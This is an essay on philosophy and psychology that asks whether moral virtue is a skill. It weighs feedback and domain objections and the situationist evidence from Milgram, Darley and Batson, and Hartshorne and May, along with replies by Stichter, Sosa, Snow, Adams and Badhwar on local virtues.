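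Swartwood himself replies that people can get feedback by reasoning about cases, and he illustrates this with Mohandas Gandhi's disputes over *ahimsa*, or nonviolence. A calf at Gandhi's ashram, the religious community where he lived, was maimed and in agony, and a surgeon said nothing could be done for it. After discussion, the community had it killed painlessly by injection. Outraged critics wrote that no one has a right to take life. Gandhi answered that it must then be wrong to use disinfectant against mosquitoes, and wrong to kill a man who is running about with a sword and killing everyone he meets, if no one can take him alive. Hardly anyone believes either is wrong, so the critics' principle could not be right.

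Swartwood draws a better principle from Gandhi's remarks, that killing or causing pain is right if a person does it selflessly and it is necessary to protect those in his care or to sustain his own body. Gandhi could then apply it to a case he was unsure about, the monkeys threatening the ashram's fruit trees. If every harmless way of keeping them off failed, and the community needed the fruit to live, the principle would allow the least harmful method that worked.

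Analogies can help in a similar way. A best man who has lost his wallet and phone will miss his brother's wedding unless he takes a train ticket sticking out of a rich stranger's jacket. It would be right to take a stranger's adrenaline pen to save an allergic child who has been stung, if the owner could not be found, but missing a wedding is much less bad than a child's death. It would be wrong to take a neighbour's car to get one's mother to a film on time, and Swartwood doubts that taking the ticket is relevantly different. By working through such cases, a person can learn what her values require, how they fit together when they conflict, and whether she should give one of them up. Considering whether to give up a value matters for Stichter's objection, because it means that a person can practise judging ends as well as pursuing them.

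Swartwood has described a real way for people to correct themselves, and it is plainly better than waiting twenty years to see how things turn out. But a chess player who misjudges a position loses the game whatever she thinks of her move, whereas a person reasoning about cases is checking some of her judgments against others. A landowner two centuries ago who was sure that a master may strike his servants would have treated that as one of his clear cases and used it to test the doubtful ones. Swartwood can say that the process includes listening to people who see things differently. The landowner might well have changed his mind if he had listened to his servants, but he would first have had to think them worth listening to.

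Swartwood also points out that teachers and doctors often get late and ambiguous feedback, yet we still call teaching and diagnosis skills. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands instant feedback. But a biopsy will sometimes test a doctor's uncertain diagnosis, so the feedback objection still holds in a weaker form. People can learn from their mistakes in many particular decisions and can make their values more coherent, but it is doubtful that they get the kind of correction that would make them experts on how much room each thing should have in a life.

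### Too many domains for one skill

Shepherd leaves open whether virtue is a skill. He asks how good a person could expect to become at acting morally if she made it her main aim, as an athlete does with a sport. He thinks most adults are morally competent, meaning they can usually tell right from wrong in everyday life and usually do what is right. A morally skilled person would be far better than this, as a professional hockey player is far better than somebody's father who plays at the local rink at weekends. She would find and do the best thing, even in difficult or unusual situations.

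Shepherd defines an action domain as a cluster of types of action and goals that gives learners common targets and is organised around at least one ideal of success. In sport the ideal is usually to win, and in medicine it is to help patients and avoid harming them. Morality cannot be a separate domain, since moral questions come up in all of them, at the dentist's and on the rugby field as well as at family reunions. So a person with what he calls global moral skill would have to be excellent either in one enormous domain, such as living or all-things-considered decisions, or across all or most of the domains in which moral questions arise.

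Shepherd's argument that human beings cannot achieve this rests on how people learn skills. Learning takes time, and a great deal of it in a complex domain. It is also specific to a domain. A skilled hockey player starts nearly from scratch at chess, and Shepherd thinks that a morally skilled professor would start nearly from scratch on a battlefield. He accepts that some learning carries over between similar domains, but says that something is lost even then. A learner also needs stable, immediate feedback that is precise enough to show her the difference between doing something fairly well and doing it very well. People rarely get such feedback about the moral side of what they do.

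A further difficulty is that moral practice never stops. A basketball player does not pick up bad basketball habits in a classroom, but a person acts morally or immorally, and learns from it, wherever she is. The lessons are inconsistent, since her colleagues may reward her for a kind of bluntness that hurts her sister. Shepherd concludes that global moral skill is practically impossible for humans, though he allows that some psychologically superior being might acquire it in a morally advanced society that provided the right sort of practice.

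Stichter, responding to a similar criticism from the philosopher Mark Alfano, accepted that moral skill is hard to acquire and suggested that we should first get people above a minimal threshold. He expected this to be easier because people get clearer feedback on immoral actions. Shepherd thinks this is right as far as it goes, but asks why we should talk of skill if the goal is competence. For example, scolding a child for lying teaches her not to lie, but not how to break bad news gracefully.

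Shepherd thinks moral skill may be possible in a limited part of life, because situations there are more regular and feedback is clearer. He describes a man who works as a ski patroller in winter and a rafting guide in summer, and who learns to be patient with tourists, brave in danger, and calm and sympathetic with people who are badly hurt. Some of this might help him wait tables in a busy restaurant. Shepherd also describes an excellent professor who handles the differences in power between students, colleagues and administrators, keeps her doctoral students confident and interested in their work, and is honest and charitable with her department. He says that if the two changed places, each would be out of their depth, morally as well as in other ways.

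Even these local skills can easily fail, because moral considerations from outside a job can arise within it. A student who has come to talk about a paper may be in despair, and the professor has to notice this and stop teaching philosophy. People rarely get to practise such switches, and it is often hard to tell whether a situation is familiar. Shepherd compares moral skill to returning serve in tennis, where even the best players often fail. He says he tries to be a skilled parent but often fails, for example when his child enters a new phase or he is unusually tired.

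The exchange of jobs is less damaging than it first appears. Suppose that on her first day on the slopes the professor finds a frightened man with a broken leg. She tells him truthfully that she does not know how long help will take, and stays with him in the snow. Her honesty and kindness seem to have carried over to the new job. She lacks knowledge of splints and sledges, and perhaps of how to talk to someone in shock. Shepherd himself suggests that moral skill in a job may depend on ordinary skill in it. But this only partly helps skill theorists, because they believe that knowing how to help is part of being kind.

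The number of domains is a problem only for someone who would have to be good in all of them. A wise person has to live one life, which may include a job or two, a family, some friends, money worries and illness, and she has decades to learn about those. She need not know how to behave as a platoon commander, and if she is wise she will know that she doesn't know, which is a use of the metacognitive ability on Swartwood's list. So Shepherd's argument is strong against excellence in every domain but weaker against wisdom about one's own life, where it relies mostly on the lack of feedback. He is surely right that such wisdom would be precarious, since sooner or later she will face a situation she has had no practice with, such as her mother becoming confused or her employer asking her to sign something false.

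### Many skills, or one role

Stichter takes a middle position, that the virtues are skills but wisdom is not a single skill. He thinks much of what philosophers call wisdom is ordinary expertise. In an example from the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse, a child is being swept down a river. A well-meaning man jumps in and swims after her, but the current is too fast for him. A wiser woman runs along the bank until she is well ahead of the child, and then jumps in. She has the same goal as the man and is no more eager to achieve it, but she knows how to reach the child.

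For Stichter, who follows Susan Wolf here, what remains is knowledge of what is good and bad for people. Knowing the value of physical safety means knowing what is worth risking it for, so nobody can know it completely without knowing the value of money, friendship and much else. All the virtues draw on this one body of knowledge. But a person who knows that she ought to risk her life for something may still be unwilling to do it, so she can have the knowledge that courage requires without being courageous. Badhwar's courageous judge can therefore know quite well what her children need from her and still be unkind to them, although Aristotle thought a courageous person could not be unkind.

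Stichter has two main reasons for denying that knowledge of how to live well is a skill. He thinks its target is too broad and vague for useful feedback, and that people can acquire it in more than one way. The second reason is weak, because people can learn Portuguese in a classroom or in a market, and speaking it is still one skill. Tsai's objection to the first is that virtue has the same ultimate goal as wisdom, a good life, so if vagueness prevents wisdom from being a skill, it prevents virtue from being one too. Stichter can answer that kindness also has nearer goals, such as comforting someone who is grieving, and that people can see whether they have achieved them. But he also suggests that living well may be made up of more definite ends, which brings him close to Tsai's hierarchy of smaller goals.

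It is also unclear how much Stichter gains by calling wisdom knowledge instead of skill. He says that people gain it gradually through experience, but by his own account of expertise, experience stops improving people unless they seek out and correct their errors. A person who has no good way of finding out that she overvalues money has no good way of learning what money is worth, whether we call that learning a skill or acquiring knowledge.

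Dougherty thinks philosophers on both sides have compared virtue with the wrong thing. Annas, for example, holds that anyone with a skill of the relevant kind is driven to keep improving. But someone could be the best builder in the world and no longer care about getting better. Certain people ought to keep improving, though, and in medicine we expect this only of doctors. So Dougherty compares the virtuous person with a good doctor or a good cobbler, who has a skill and also meets the demands of a position. In a passage that Shepherd quotes, Dougherty adds that a human being's activity is living, so the virtuous person's distinctive skill would be "skill at living".

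Dougherty's comparison explains why nobody can resign from virtue but not how anyone learns the role, so the problem of feedback remains. A cobbler learns her trade partly from customers who bring back shoes that leak. A woman deciding how to divide her time between work and family also hears complaints, but her manager and her children are each asking for more of it.

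## How consistent people's moral conduct is across situations

The claim that virtue guides a person's whole life can be read as an ideal or as a description of how people behave. Experiments can't refute the ideal, but they can test the description. Since the 1920s, psychologists have studied whether people who are honest or kind in one setting tend to be so in others. In the late 1990s, Harman and Doris began to use the results to argue against Aristotle's account of virtue.

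### The situationist argument

Harman and Doris are situationists, which means they think that differences in situation explain conduct better than global traits do. Their argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in a reconstruction by the philosopher Christian Miller, runs roughly like this:

1. If most people had virtues that were global traits, most people would behave virtuously across the various kinds of situation that call for it.
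2. Careful observation shows that most people don't.
3. So most people do not have such virtues.

Situationists doubt that people have consistent vices, just as they doubt that people have consistent virtues. A man who walks past a stranger in trouble may carry a neighbour's shopping upstairs an hour later, so he isn't reliably callous.

The conclusion is about most people, and Doris admits that a few may be virtuous in all situations. Harman went further and wrote that there may be no such thing as character, though he later qualified this. Both allow for stable local traits, so the nurse who is truthful on her ward and evasive at home would not surprise them.

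In *Character and Consistency*, a chapter of his book *Lack of Character* (2002), Doris expects a person with a trait to show it with a probability well above chance, though not every time, including in situations that make it somewhat difficult. Nearly everybody is friendly at a good party, so friendliness there is poor evidence of a friendly character. A dull party full of strangers is a better test, because only some people will make an effort.

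Doris offers another explanation for the regularity we see in the people we know. Most of us spend our time with the same few people in the same few places, and regular surroundings produce regular conduct. The local traits he has in mind are very narrow, so someone may repeatedly help in one situation and repeatedly fail to help in another that looks much like it. Badhwar thinks a person's virtues go together within a broad area of life such as work, but Doris thinks conflicting traits often occur within a single area. For example, a scholar might be scrupulous about her data but careless about crediting her students.

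### Hurry, authority and a dime

Harman and Doris concentrated on compassion, because psychologists had studied helping far more than other kinds of moral conduct.

In 1973 John Darley and Daniel Batson sent students at Princeton Theological Seminary across campus to give a talk, and told some of them that they were late. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, who was working for the experimenters. Of the students with time to spare, 63 percent offered help, compared with 10 percent of those in the greatest hurry. There were only 40 students, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the gap is very large. *The Possibility of Virtue* (Alzola, 2012) cites a later study of employees in four cultures that supported the same effect.

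In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in the 1960s, participants believed they were giving electric shocks to a man in another room whenever he answered a question wrongly, raising the voltage by 15 volts each time. The man was an actor and received no shocks. In the version that philosophers discuss most, at 270 volts he screamed in agony and demanded to be let out. Eighty percent of participants went at least that far, and 65 percent continued to the last switch, at 450 volts.

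Milgram also varied the set-up. When the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, 21 percent obeyed to the end, and when participants could choose the voltage themselves, 3 percent gave the maximum. When somebody else pressed the switch and the participant only helped with other tasks, 93 percent continued to the end. In another version, two experimenters gave contradictory orders at 150 volts, and participants stopped there or one step later.

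The researchers in both sets of experiments observed each person in only one situation, so they never saw anyone behave inconsistently, but they could still infer that many would. Darley and Batson randomly assigned students to be hurried or unhurried, so the two groups were probably much alike. If 63 percent of the unhurried students helped and 10 percent of the hurried ones did, then about half of all the students would have helped only if they had time to spare. Milgram's figures support a similar inference, since 65 percent obeyed an experimenter in the room and 21 percent obeyed one on the telephone, though the experimenter's location shouldn't affect whether a compassionate person responds to the screams.

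Some of these findings have held up much better than others, and Milgram's has held up well. Jerry Burger repeated the experiment in 2009, stopping everyone at 150 volts for ethical reasons, and found that 70 percent were ready to continue, compared with 82.5 percent of Milgram's participants at the same point.

In a famous experiment, Alice Isen and Paula Levin left a dime in the coin slot of some public telephones and then had a woman drop a folder of papers in front of whoever had used the phone. Of the people who found a dime, 88 percent helped her, compared with 4 percent of those who didn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions problems in replicating this result but adds that many other studies of mood and helping found a similar pattern. Critics have also raised serious doubts about the Stanford prison experiment, in which Philip Zimbardo had students play guards and prisoners,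 and some want it removed from textbooks. The situationist argument doesn't depend on either experiment, but much of its early force came from the idea that finding a dime could make a person kind.

In a 1969 laboratory experiment, participants heard a crash and a woman's cries from the next room. Of those who were alone, 70 percent went to help, but only 7 percent did so when they were sitting with a stranger who ignored the noise. Fifty years later, Richard Philpot and colleagues watched 219 security-camera recordings of aggressive incidents in cities in the Netherlands, South Africa and the United Kingdom. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9 percent of them, but on average fewer than 4 of the roughly 16 bystanders present did, so any one bystander was more likely than not to do nothing.

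### Cheating at school

To see whether a person's conduct is consistent, researchers have to observe the same people in different settings. Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May did this in the 1920s with thousands of American schoolchildren. They gave the children chances to copy answers from a key, keep writing after the teacher had called time, and peek while solving a puzzle. The children could also cheat on homework, exaggerate their results in athletic contests, cheat at party games, or steal coins from a box. Later the researchers asked the children about their conduct, which gave them a chance to lie about it.

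Hartshorne and May found that almost all the children they tested cheated some of the time, though they had expected to find honest children and dishonest children. About 7 percent never cheated, and fewer than 4 percent cheated at every chance. Copying from an answer key on one test had a correlation of 0.70 with copying from a key on a similar test on another day. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the children ranked in exactly the same order both times, and 0 that one result didn't help predict the other.) But copying from a key had a correlation of only 0.29 with continuing to work after time was up. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty was not an "inner entity" and that a child behaved similarly in different situations only to the extent that the situations were alike.

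Psychologists often give 0.23 as the average correlation between two of the single tests, which is typical of the field. According to W. W. Norton's textbook account, *The Person-Situation Debate*, critics of personality traits claimed that correlations between behaviour in one situation and in another seldom exceed 0.30, or at most 0.40.

### What an average can predict

Defenders of traits have a good statistical answer, which the psychologist Seymour Epstein argued from the late 1970s. A single test is a poor measure of a trait because chance affects the result. A child may be ill that day, not notice the answer key, or already know the answers. These chance effects tend to cancel out over many tests, just as a teacher can judge a pupil's arithmetic better from forty sums than from one.

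The Spearman-Brown formula gives the size of the improvement. If the average correlation between single tests is r, and we average a person's results over k tests, the reliability of the average is

(k × r) / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Reliability here means the expected correlation between this average and the average of another k tests of the same sort. With r at 0.23 and k at 9, the reliability is 2.07/2.84, or about 0.73. This is high for psychology, and it comes from the same data that Hartshorne and May took as evidence against a trait of honesty.

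The average is less good at predicting a single occasion. Its expected correlation with one further test is about 0.41, and even an average over an unlimited number of tests could not correlate above 0.48, the square root of 0.23. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve, and take 100 children who score in the more honest half of their school. By luck alone, 50 of them would be in the more honest half next time.

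| Measured by | Checked against | Correlation | Of 100 children in the more honest half, how many are there again |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | One other test | 0.23 | 57 |
| Average of nine tests | One other test | 0.41 | 63 |
| Average of nine tests | Average of nine others | 0.73 | 76 |

Both sides can cite Hartshorne and May because they want to predict different things. Doris's example, which Alzola quotes, is hiring a babysitter. Parents need to be confident that he will not harm their children next Tuesday between seven and eleven, and a good average over his career is not enough. By contrast, a school choosing a pupil to look after the charity box for a year will do much better with the nine-test average than with one test, and better with either than by drawing lots. The nurse's husband is in the parents' position. He wants to know whether she is hiding a debt from him, and her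 years of candour on the ward are weak evidence about that.

David Funder and Daniel Ozer pointed out in 1983 that the effects of situations in several famous experiments, including Milgram's, come to about 0.4 when expressed as correlations. Situationists sometimes treat a correlation of 0.4 between personal differences and behavior as negligible, but by that standard the effects of situations are negligible too.

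But a high correlation between averages shows only that children keep roughly the same rank, not that any of them is honest. In a school where nearly everybody cheats, a child can rank high by cheating a little less than the others. The reliability of 0.73 also applies only to more tests like Hartshorne and May's, which were mostly small temptations at school and at play, and not to how the same children later treated their elderly parents.

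The psychologist William Fleeson and his colleagues developed whole trait theory to account for both sets of findings. In this theory, a trait is the whole spread of a person's conduct over time. A sociable woman is silent on some afternoons and a shy one is lively at some parties, but over several weeks the sociable woman will be more outgoing on average, and the difference will persist over the next several weeks. The theory also explains a person's spread of behaviour by her goals, her picture of herself and what she has learned to expect in various settings.

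Most of the evidence for the theory concerns ordinary personality traits such as extraversion, and it is less clear that the theory fits virtues. Someone who is sociable on average is sociable. But we judge honesty, and perhaps courage, more by a person's worst conduct than by their average. We would not call a club treasurer honest if he handled the money properly for fifty-one weeks and stole it all in the fifty-second.

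### From a die roll to a bus fare

Economists have recently tested whether people who cheat in a laboratory also cheat outside it. Dai, Galeotti and Villeval (2016), in *Cheating in the Lab Predicts Fraud in the Field*, recruited 279 public transport passengers in Lyon, France. Each passenger rolled a die under a cup, where nobody else could see it, and reported the result for money. Each also played a game in which they chose whether to buy a ticket for an imaginary bus. To find out who actually dodged fares, the researchers offered a new ticket in exchange for a validated one, which only passengers who had paid could produce. They also asked passengers about their habits and recruited some who had just paid a fine.

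Complete liars were more common among passengers without a validated ticket. People who lied about the die, but less than they could have, were most common among passengers who had a valid ticket but admitted to occasionally dodging the fare. The researchers then repeated the study with students, overpaying them at the end to see who would mention it, and dishonesty in the laboratory was again associated with dishonesty outside it. Dai and colleagues reached the same conclusion in the version they published in 2018.

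The situation also made a difference. Passengers who had just paid a fine were more honest about the die than other fare-dodgers, but not in the bus game. Some passengers who had no ticket but said they never dodged fares were more honest in the bus game, where the experimenters could check their decisions afterwards, than about the die, which nobody could check. They presumably wanted to look honest, which is a stable motive but doesn't make people honest when nobody can find out.

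Other studies have also linked cheating on simple tasks to misconduct elsewhere. Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang found that nurses in India who reported suspiciously good die rolls were more likely to be absent from work. Alain Cohn and Michel Maréchal found that cheating over a coin toss predicted misbehaviour at school. However, John List's earlier study of sellers at open-air markets found little connection between cheating in an abstract laboratory task and cheating at the market, though it included only 17 dishonest sellers.

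Hartshorne and May were too pessimistic if they meant that cheating in one setting does not predict cheating in another at all. But the settings in this research are similar in that lying about a die, skipping a fare and skipping work all bring a small gain at the expense of an institution, with little risk. Lying to a wife or a friend is less similar, and researchers have begun to test whether the link holds there too by studying bankers and marital infidelity.

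### Virtue as a way of reasoning

In *Situationism and Virtue Ethics on the Content of Our Character*, Rachana Kamtekar (2004) argues that the experiments test for the wrong thing. Situationists, she says, look for separate dispositions to behave in stereotyped ways, cut off from how people reason, and we shouldn't be surprised that such dispositions explain little. For Aristotle and his successors, what explains a person's actions is her character as a whole, which includes her desires, her beliefs about the world and her ultimate goals. In a virtuous person these support one another, so she will be consistent by her own standards.

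Hartshorne and May wrote that a child behaves similarly in different situations insofar as he has met them, and understands them, as occasions for honesty or deception. Some children may have thought that copying from an answer key was cheating but that finishing a sentence after the bell was merely being thorough. Walter Mischel, whose 1968 book began the dispute over traits in psychology, later found something similar at a summer camp. Each child's aggression varied across situations, but in a stable pattern. For example, one child rarely answered back when another child teased him, while a second often did. Likewise, a man who bristles at criticism both at the office and at the bowling alley responds quite consistently to what he takes to be an insult, even though his conduct is inconsistent when sorted by place. Such patterns don't show that people have virtues, since a person can be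 consistently touchy.

Alzola adds that conduct is neither necessary nor sufficient for virtue. A generous person sometimes gives less than she should, and a man may deal honestly only because he fears the police. Alzola also objects to treating honesty as one trait. Cheating takes unfair advantage, lying fails to respect another person, and stealing makes property insecure, so he sees no reason to expect the same children to avoid all three. His point is sensible for the coin box and the lies, but it doesn't explain the correlation of 0.29 between copying from an answer key and continuing to work after time is up, because both are ways of cheating on a test.

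Alzola's best example comes from Milgram's reports. One participant, a businessman who had arrived smiling and confident, was stammering and twisting his hands within twenty minutes. He pushed his fist into his forehead and muttered that he wanted it to stop, yet he obeyed to the end. Another man, whom Milgram called Bruno Batta, pressed the victim's hand onto a metal plate with complete indifference and was polite to the experimenter throughout. The voltage alone would not distinguish the two men. Alzola thinks the businessman was weak-willed, since he saw what was right and failed to do it, while Batta saw nothing wrong.

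The distinction is real, and a moral educator would want to treat the two men differently. But it doesn't show that the businessman was compassionate. For Aristotle, a weak-willed man also lacks virtue, and the businessman's distress would not have helped the man in the other room. If virtue includes reliable success, as it does on Zagzebski's definition, then conduct is still evidence of whether someone has it, even though a single action seldom settles the question. Doris makes this point against psychologists who said that even habits contrary to a trait do not prove that the trait is absent. He replies that if a habit can't count against a trait, it is hard to see what could.

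A similar worry applies to the suggestion that participants had other virtues which outweighed their compassion. The hurried seminarians may have thought they owed it to the people waiting for them to be on time, and Milgram's participants may have trusted a scientist who seemed to know what he was doing. This is plausible for some of them. But it would be too easy to explain away any failure by naming another virtue the person might have been exercising, and Milgram's trembling participants did not look like people who had concluded that obedience mattered more. John Sabini and Maury Silver suggest that people in these experiments were confused and afraid of embarrassment. That fear could explain both the obedience and the silence of bystanders who sat with a calm stranger. If so, people do have a trait that isn't a virtue but shows itself in many kinds of situation.

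The dime experiment would have been the hardest case for Kamtekar, since nobody could think that finding ten cents was a reason to pick up a stranger's papers. Being late, or having an expert in charge, can at least look like a reason. But the dime experiment has had replication problems, while the effects of hurry and authority have held up better. The better-supported findings are therefore the ones in which people may have reasoned badly, and Kamtekar sees bad reasoning as a lack of virtue.

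Her reply therefore defends virtue as an ideal, but it does not support the idea that most people have attained it. Many Aristotelians are happy with this, since Aristotle thought that most people avoid wrongdoing from fear of punishment. Alzola is less comfortable with it, because he accepts that a theory of virtue must ask for something human beings can achieve. He sees that if small changes in circumstance affect how we act without our noticing, nobody may be able to acquire the virtues.

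The experiments don't rule out consistent good character. A tenth of the most hurried seminarians stopped for the man in the doorway, and 35 percent of Milgram's participants refused to go on to the last switch. It is unclear whether these people had unusually good character or happened to react well that day. Milgram found no significant differences on standard personality measures between his most obedient and most defiant participants, but he did not test whether the defiant ones would also stop for a stranger when they were late.

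## The reply that virtues are learned locally and may stay local

Philosophers who regard virtues as skills can accept most of the evidence that Harman and Doris use. A violin student plays some pieces better than others, and may play the same piece well in her own room and badly in a cold church. If honesty and kindness are skills, we should expect people to learn them just as unevenly, which would explain why some schoolchildren cheated on one test but not on another.

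Stichter defends the skill model against Harman and Doris in *The Situationist Critique of Virtue* (2018), a chapter of his book *The Skillfulness of Virtue*. In a passage from the book that Kilov quotes in *Brittle virtue or bust* (2023), Stichter writes that psychologists doubt whether people can acquire global traits, but do not doubt that they can acquire skills.

### Learning by degrees

In earlier work Stichter took his account of learning from Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus. *Virtue Epistemology and Developing Intellectual Virtue* (Wilson and Miller 2018) illustrates that account with a cook. A beginner follows the cookbook exactly. Later she learns rules that take into account who is coming to dinner and what else she is serving. Once she has many rules, she must decide which one applies and accept responsibility for the meal. If the guests enjoy it, she does the same next time, and if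 they don't, she tries something else. After years of this she no longer consults the rules.

Moral learning would go case by case in the same way. A child who knows that lying is wrong still has to work out what to say about a present she dislikes, and years later what to say to a friend whose boyfriend is seeing someone else. She may become good at one and stay clumsy at the other. Milgram's participants had probably practised following teachers' and doctors' instructions since childhood, and few can have had much practice at refusing.

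In *Comments on Stichter's The Skillfulness of Virtue*, the philosopher Mark Alfano describes Stichter as treating the experiments as a to-do list for moral improvement. If people tend to do nothing when other bystanders do nothing, someone can decide in advance to go over when a stranger collapses, even if nobody else moves. Alfano adds that the most troubling findings have mostly failed to replicate. These concerned influences that could not be reasons for anything, such as whether a person was holding hot or iced coffee. The influence of a silent crowd is easier to prepare for because people can understand how it misleads them. A bystander may reasonably but wrongly infer that someone has already checked.

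Uneven conduct fits both Stichter's view that virtue is a skill and Doris's view that people have only local traits, but the two explain it differently. If virtue is a skill, people should do best in the kinds of situation where they have practised and had their mistakes corrected, and they should improve elsewhere once they practise there. Doris expects conduct to change with details that have nothing to do with practice. Stichter discusses research in which training in "moral courage" helped people stand up to racism and other prejudice, which is some evidence for his view. But such training prepares people for a particular kind of occasion, so it is better evidence that they can acquire a local skill than that the skill will spread.

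Some virtues also offer few chances to practise. Alfano's example is courage in battle. Someone who has it does not want to be in a battle, so she won't go looking for practice, and a person who does go looking is more likely to develop a taste for combat. A generous person, however, can practise every day. So even a diligent learner would progress faster in some virtues than in others.

Alfano also thinks that Stichter assumes, without much argument, that moral life is regular enough to learn from. When police pepper-spray a protester, she gets quick and painful feedback, but she can't learn from it whether her cause is just. This weakens the appeal to what psychologists accept, because they doubt that people can become expert in irregular fields such as picking stocks.

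### The driver on ice

Ernest Sosa, a philosopher known mainly for his work on knowledge, offered an analogy that Stichter adopts. A competent driver drives safely and, once she has directions, reaches her destination efficiently. Over the years people have discovered that weather, poor light, phone calls and alcohol affect how well she does this, and some of these discoveries must have surprised them. They corrected their picture of the competent driver but still believed that competent drivers exist. Nobody concludes, as a "driving situationist" might, that driving competence is a myth and only the conditions matter. Sosa thinks the experiments on helping and obedience likewise call for "correction, not rejection" of virtue theory, a phrase that Doris and Amaya (2018) quote in *Epistemic Situationism*.

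Sosa defines intellectual competence more exactly, as a disposition to succeed when the person is within a certain range of shape and situation. Drink puts a driver in bad shape, and ice puts her in a bad situation. Neither shows that she can't drive, since she would get home safely if she were sober and the road were dry. Piovarchy (2023) similarly argues that stress, ambiguity and unfamiliar surroundings can temporarily impair people's ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. On this account, a student who hurried past the man in the doorway may have been a kind person who was temporarily unable to show it.

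Ice is a good reason to drive more slowly, and drivers learn to respond to it. Stichter concludes that people should be able to learn similar adjustments in their moral conduct. Doris gives much the same advice, although he takes it as a reason not to rely on character. In *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics* (1998), he imagines that a colleague you have long flirted with invites you to dinner, with wine, while your spouse is out of town. If you trust your character, you may go. Doris thinks you should stay away, because your sincere belief in fidelity may not keep you faithful after a few glasses. Stichter can agree, and add that someone who knows this about himself and declines has learned something about being faithful, just as a driver who leaves her car at home before a party has learned something about driving.

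But we judge drivers mainly by how they do in ordinary conditions, and a driver who skids on black ice may still be a good one, whereas Aristotle, as Doris points out, thinks virtue is typically a matter of acting well in the most difficult circumstances. We don't call a man honest if he tells the truth only when he has nothing to lose by it. Sosa can reply that every competence has limits, and that few people would call a man dishonest for lying under torture. That seems right, but then the argument depends on which conditions excuse failure, as black ice does for a driver. Being late for a talk is more like rain, which any licensed driver should be able to handle, so a person who helps only when she has time to spare is not very kind.

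Doris and Amaya expect many situationists to accept Sosa's point, but they question whether it is a victory for virtue theory. An insurance company can set premiums using a modest notion of a safe driver, but philosophers have wanted virtue to do more, such as guiding people's aspirations. Philip Pettit concedes that the experiments reveal virtue to be "a frail reed" but still thinks it worth attending to. Doris and Amaya leave open whether people should aspire to something so frail, since some will find it uninspiring and others will think only realistic aspirations are worth having.

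The analogy also fits the nurse badly. When she changes the subject with her daughter, she may be sober, rested and in no hurry, so nothing is interfering with an ability she would otherwise show. She is more like a woman who drives well around her own town but has never learned to drive on a motorway. Kilov objects more generally that ice and drink interfere with a skill from outside, whereas skill is narrow by nature.

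### What the nurse has

Skill theorists and their allies disagree about what to call the honesty that the nurse shows on her ward. Nancy Snow would treat it as a beginning. She and Daniel Russell draw on a psychological model in which a personality consists of elements such as beliefs, feelings and goals. Situations can trigger these elements, and the elements can trigger one another. The sight of a snake may cause fear, and so may the thought of one. Snow takes a character trait to be a cluster of elements that repeatedly occur together. Like Kamtekar, Snow and Russell expect people to be consistent across situations that those people see as alike.

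Snow imagines that she is reliably compassionate, but only towards small animals. She realises that this doesn't fit with her goal of being a truly compassionate person. So she imagines the troubles of people in need, learns to pick up signs of distress, and practises responding to them until it becomes a habit. She says this is not easy. Russell agrees that people develop virtue slowly and piecemeal. A person becomes courageous first in the areas where she first practises, and then in others.

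On this view, the nurse could extend her honesty to her family if she noticed the gap and minded it. She already knows from work how to sit down with someone, say the hard thing early and stay for the questions. She might tell her husband about the debt badly, but she would have those skills to draw on. Russell adds that a consistent trait is a virtue only if the person's own standard of consistency is a good one. The nurse may be consistent by her own standard, but if she is wrong about what she owes her family, her stable trait still falls short of honesty.

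Annas agrees that people learn virtue in stages, but she sets a very high standard for completing the process. Her expert can apply a skill in new situations without further learning, and her learner has a drive to keep improving. If the nurse were satisfied with being truthful only at work, Annas would have reason to doubt that the nurse was still learning honesty.

Wilson and Miller point out how much Snow's process demands. A person must see her own shortcomings accurately, know how to break old habits, and already want to be virtuous. They describe someone who is endlessly curious about his favourite sports team and nothing else. If he has no wish to be more inquisitive, he won't begin, and Snow's account doesn't explain where the wish comes from. It also leaves out the role of other people and institutions. The nurse learned candour in a hospital that expected it of her, but a family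 that prefers not to talk about money may never give her a reason to reflect. These objections are reasons to expect fewer people to extend their virtues in this way, but they don't show that nobody can.

Robert Adams sees no need to treat local virtues as unfinished. He argues in *A Theory of Virtue* that virtues consist of modules, or "micro-virtues", which correspond to distinct sorts of situation. Physical and moral courage are examples, since a man may run into a burning house yet never contradict his boss. People learn to appreciate what matters in a kind of situation only after some exposure to it, and a person with several modules has a broader virtue than someone with one. In *Comments on Intelligent Virtue* (2015), Adams notes that Annas offers unified virtue as an ideal to aspire to, not as a description of anyone's actual character. He thinks people are better guided by the good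 traits they really have, which do not always go together.

On Adams's view, the nurse has a module for giving patients hard news and perhaps another for owning up to mistakes at work, but she lacks one for telling her family about her failings. The view doesn't imply that she will find this easier than anyone else would, since she may have to learn it largely from conversations at home. But she can already take credit for her honesty at work, even if it never spreads to her life at home.

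But the modules need not follow the boundaries between places. The psychologist Darcia Narvaez, whose work Stichter uses, divides moral expertise into 84 skills of perceiving, focusing one's motives, judging and acting. If Narvaez is right, the nurse may notice her daughter's worry at home as quickly as she would notice a patient's on the ward, but then fail when she has to speak.

Badhwar, who thinks that a courageous judge can be an unkind mother, would be the most generous to the nurse. For Badhwar, honesty at work can be a full virtue, with its own practical wisdom, even if the nurse never becomes honest at home. Badhwar also thinks the virtues go together within such an area, so the nurse should also be fair to junior colleagues and brave enough to question a consultant's decision. If the nurse were candid with patients but spiteful to students, Badhwar would have to conclude that she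 was not fully honest even at work. Doris expects mixtures like that, so evidence about how people behave within a single job would help decide between him and Badhwar.

### How narrow a virtue can be

In his 1998 paper Doris suggests that we can still evaluate people by their local traits, such as being "dime-finding, dropped-paper compassionate." Adams is willing to divide courage into modules, but only up to a point. According to Kilov, Adams thinks it "ridiculous" to call it courage if a person shows it only when sailing in rough weather with friends. Badhwar also rules out virtues this narrow.

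One way to test a local trait is to ask whether the person responds to the value itself. Suppose a man steers calmly through a gale with his friends aboard but has been timid everywhere else. We can keep the danger and the stakes the same and change details that shouldn't matter, such as by imagining strangers in the boat or his friends in a car on a flooded road. If he would be steady for his friends anywhere but not for strangers, he is responding to friendship. If he is steady only in that boat, he is probably used to it, like the sailors whose calm Aristotle distinguishes from courage. If he panics in the car only because he can't tell how deep the water is, he may lack knowledge rather than courage.

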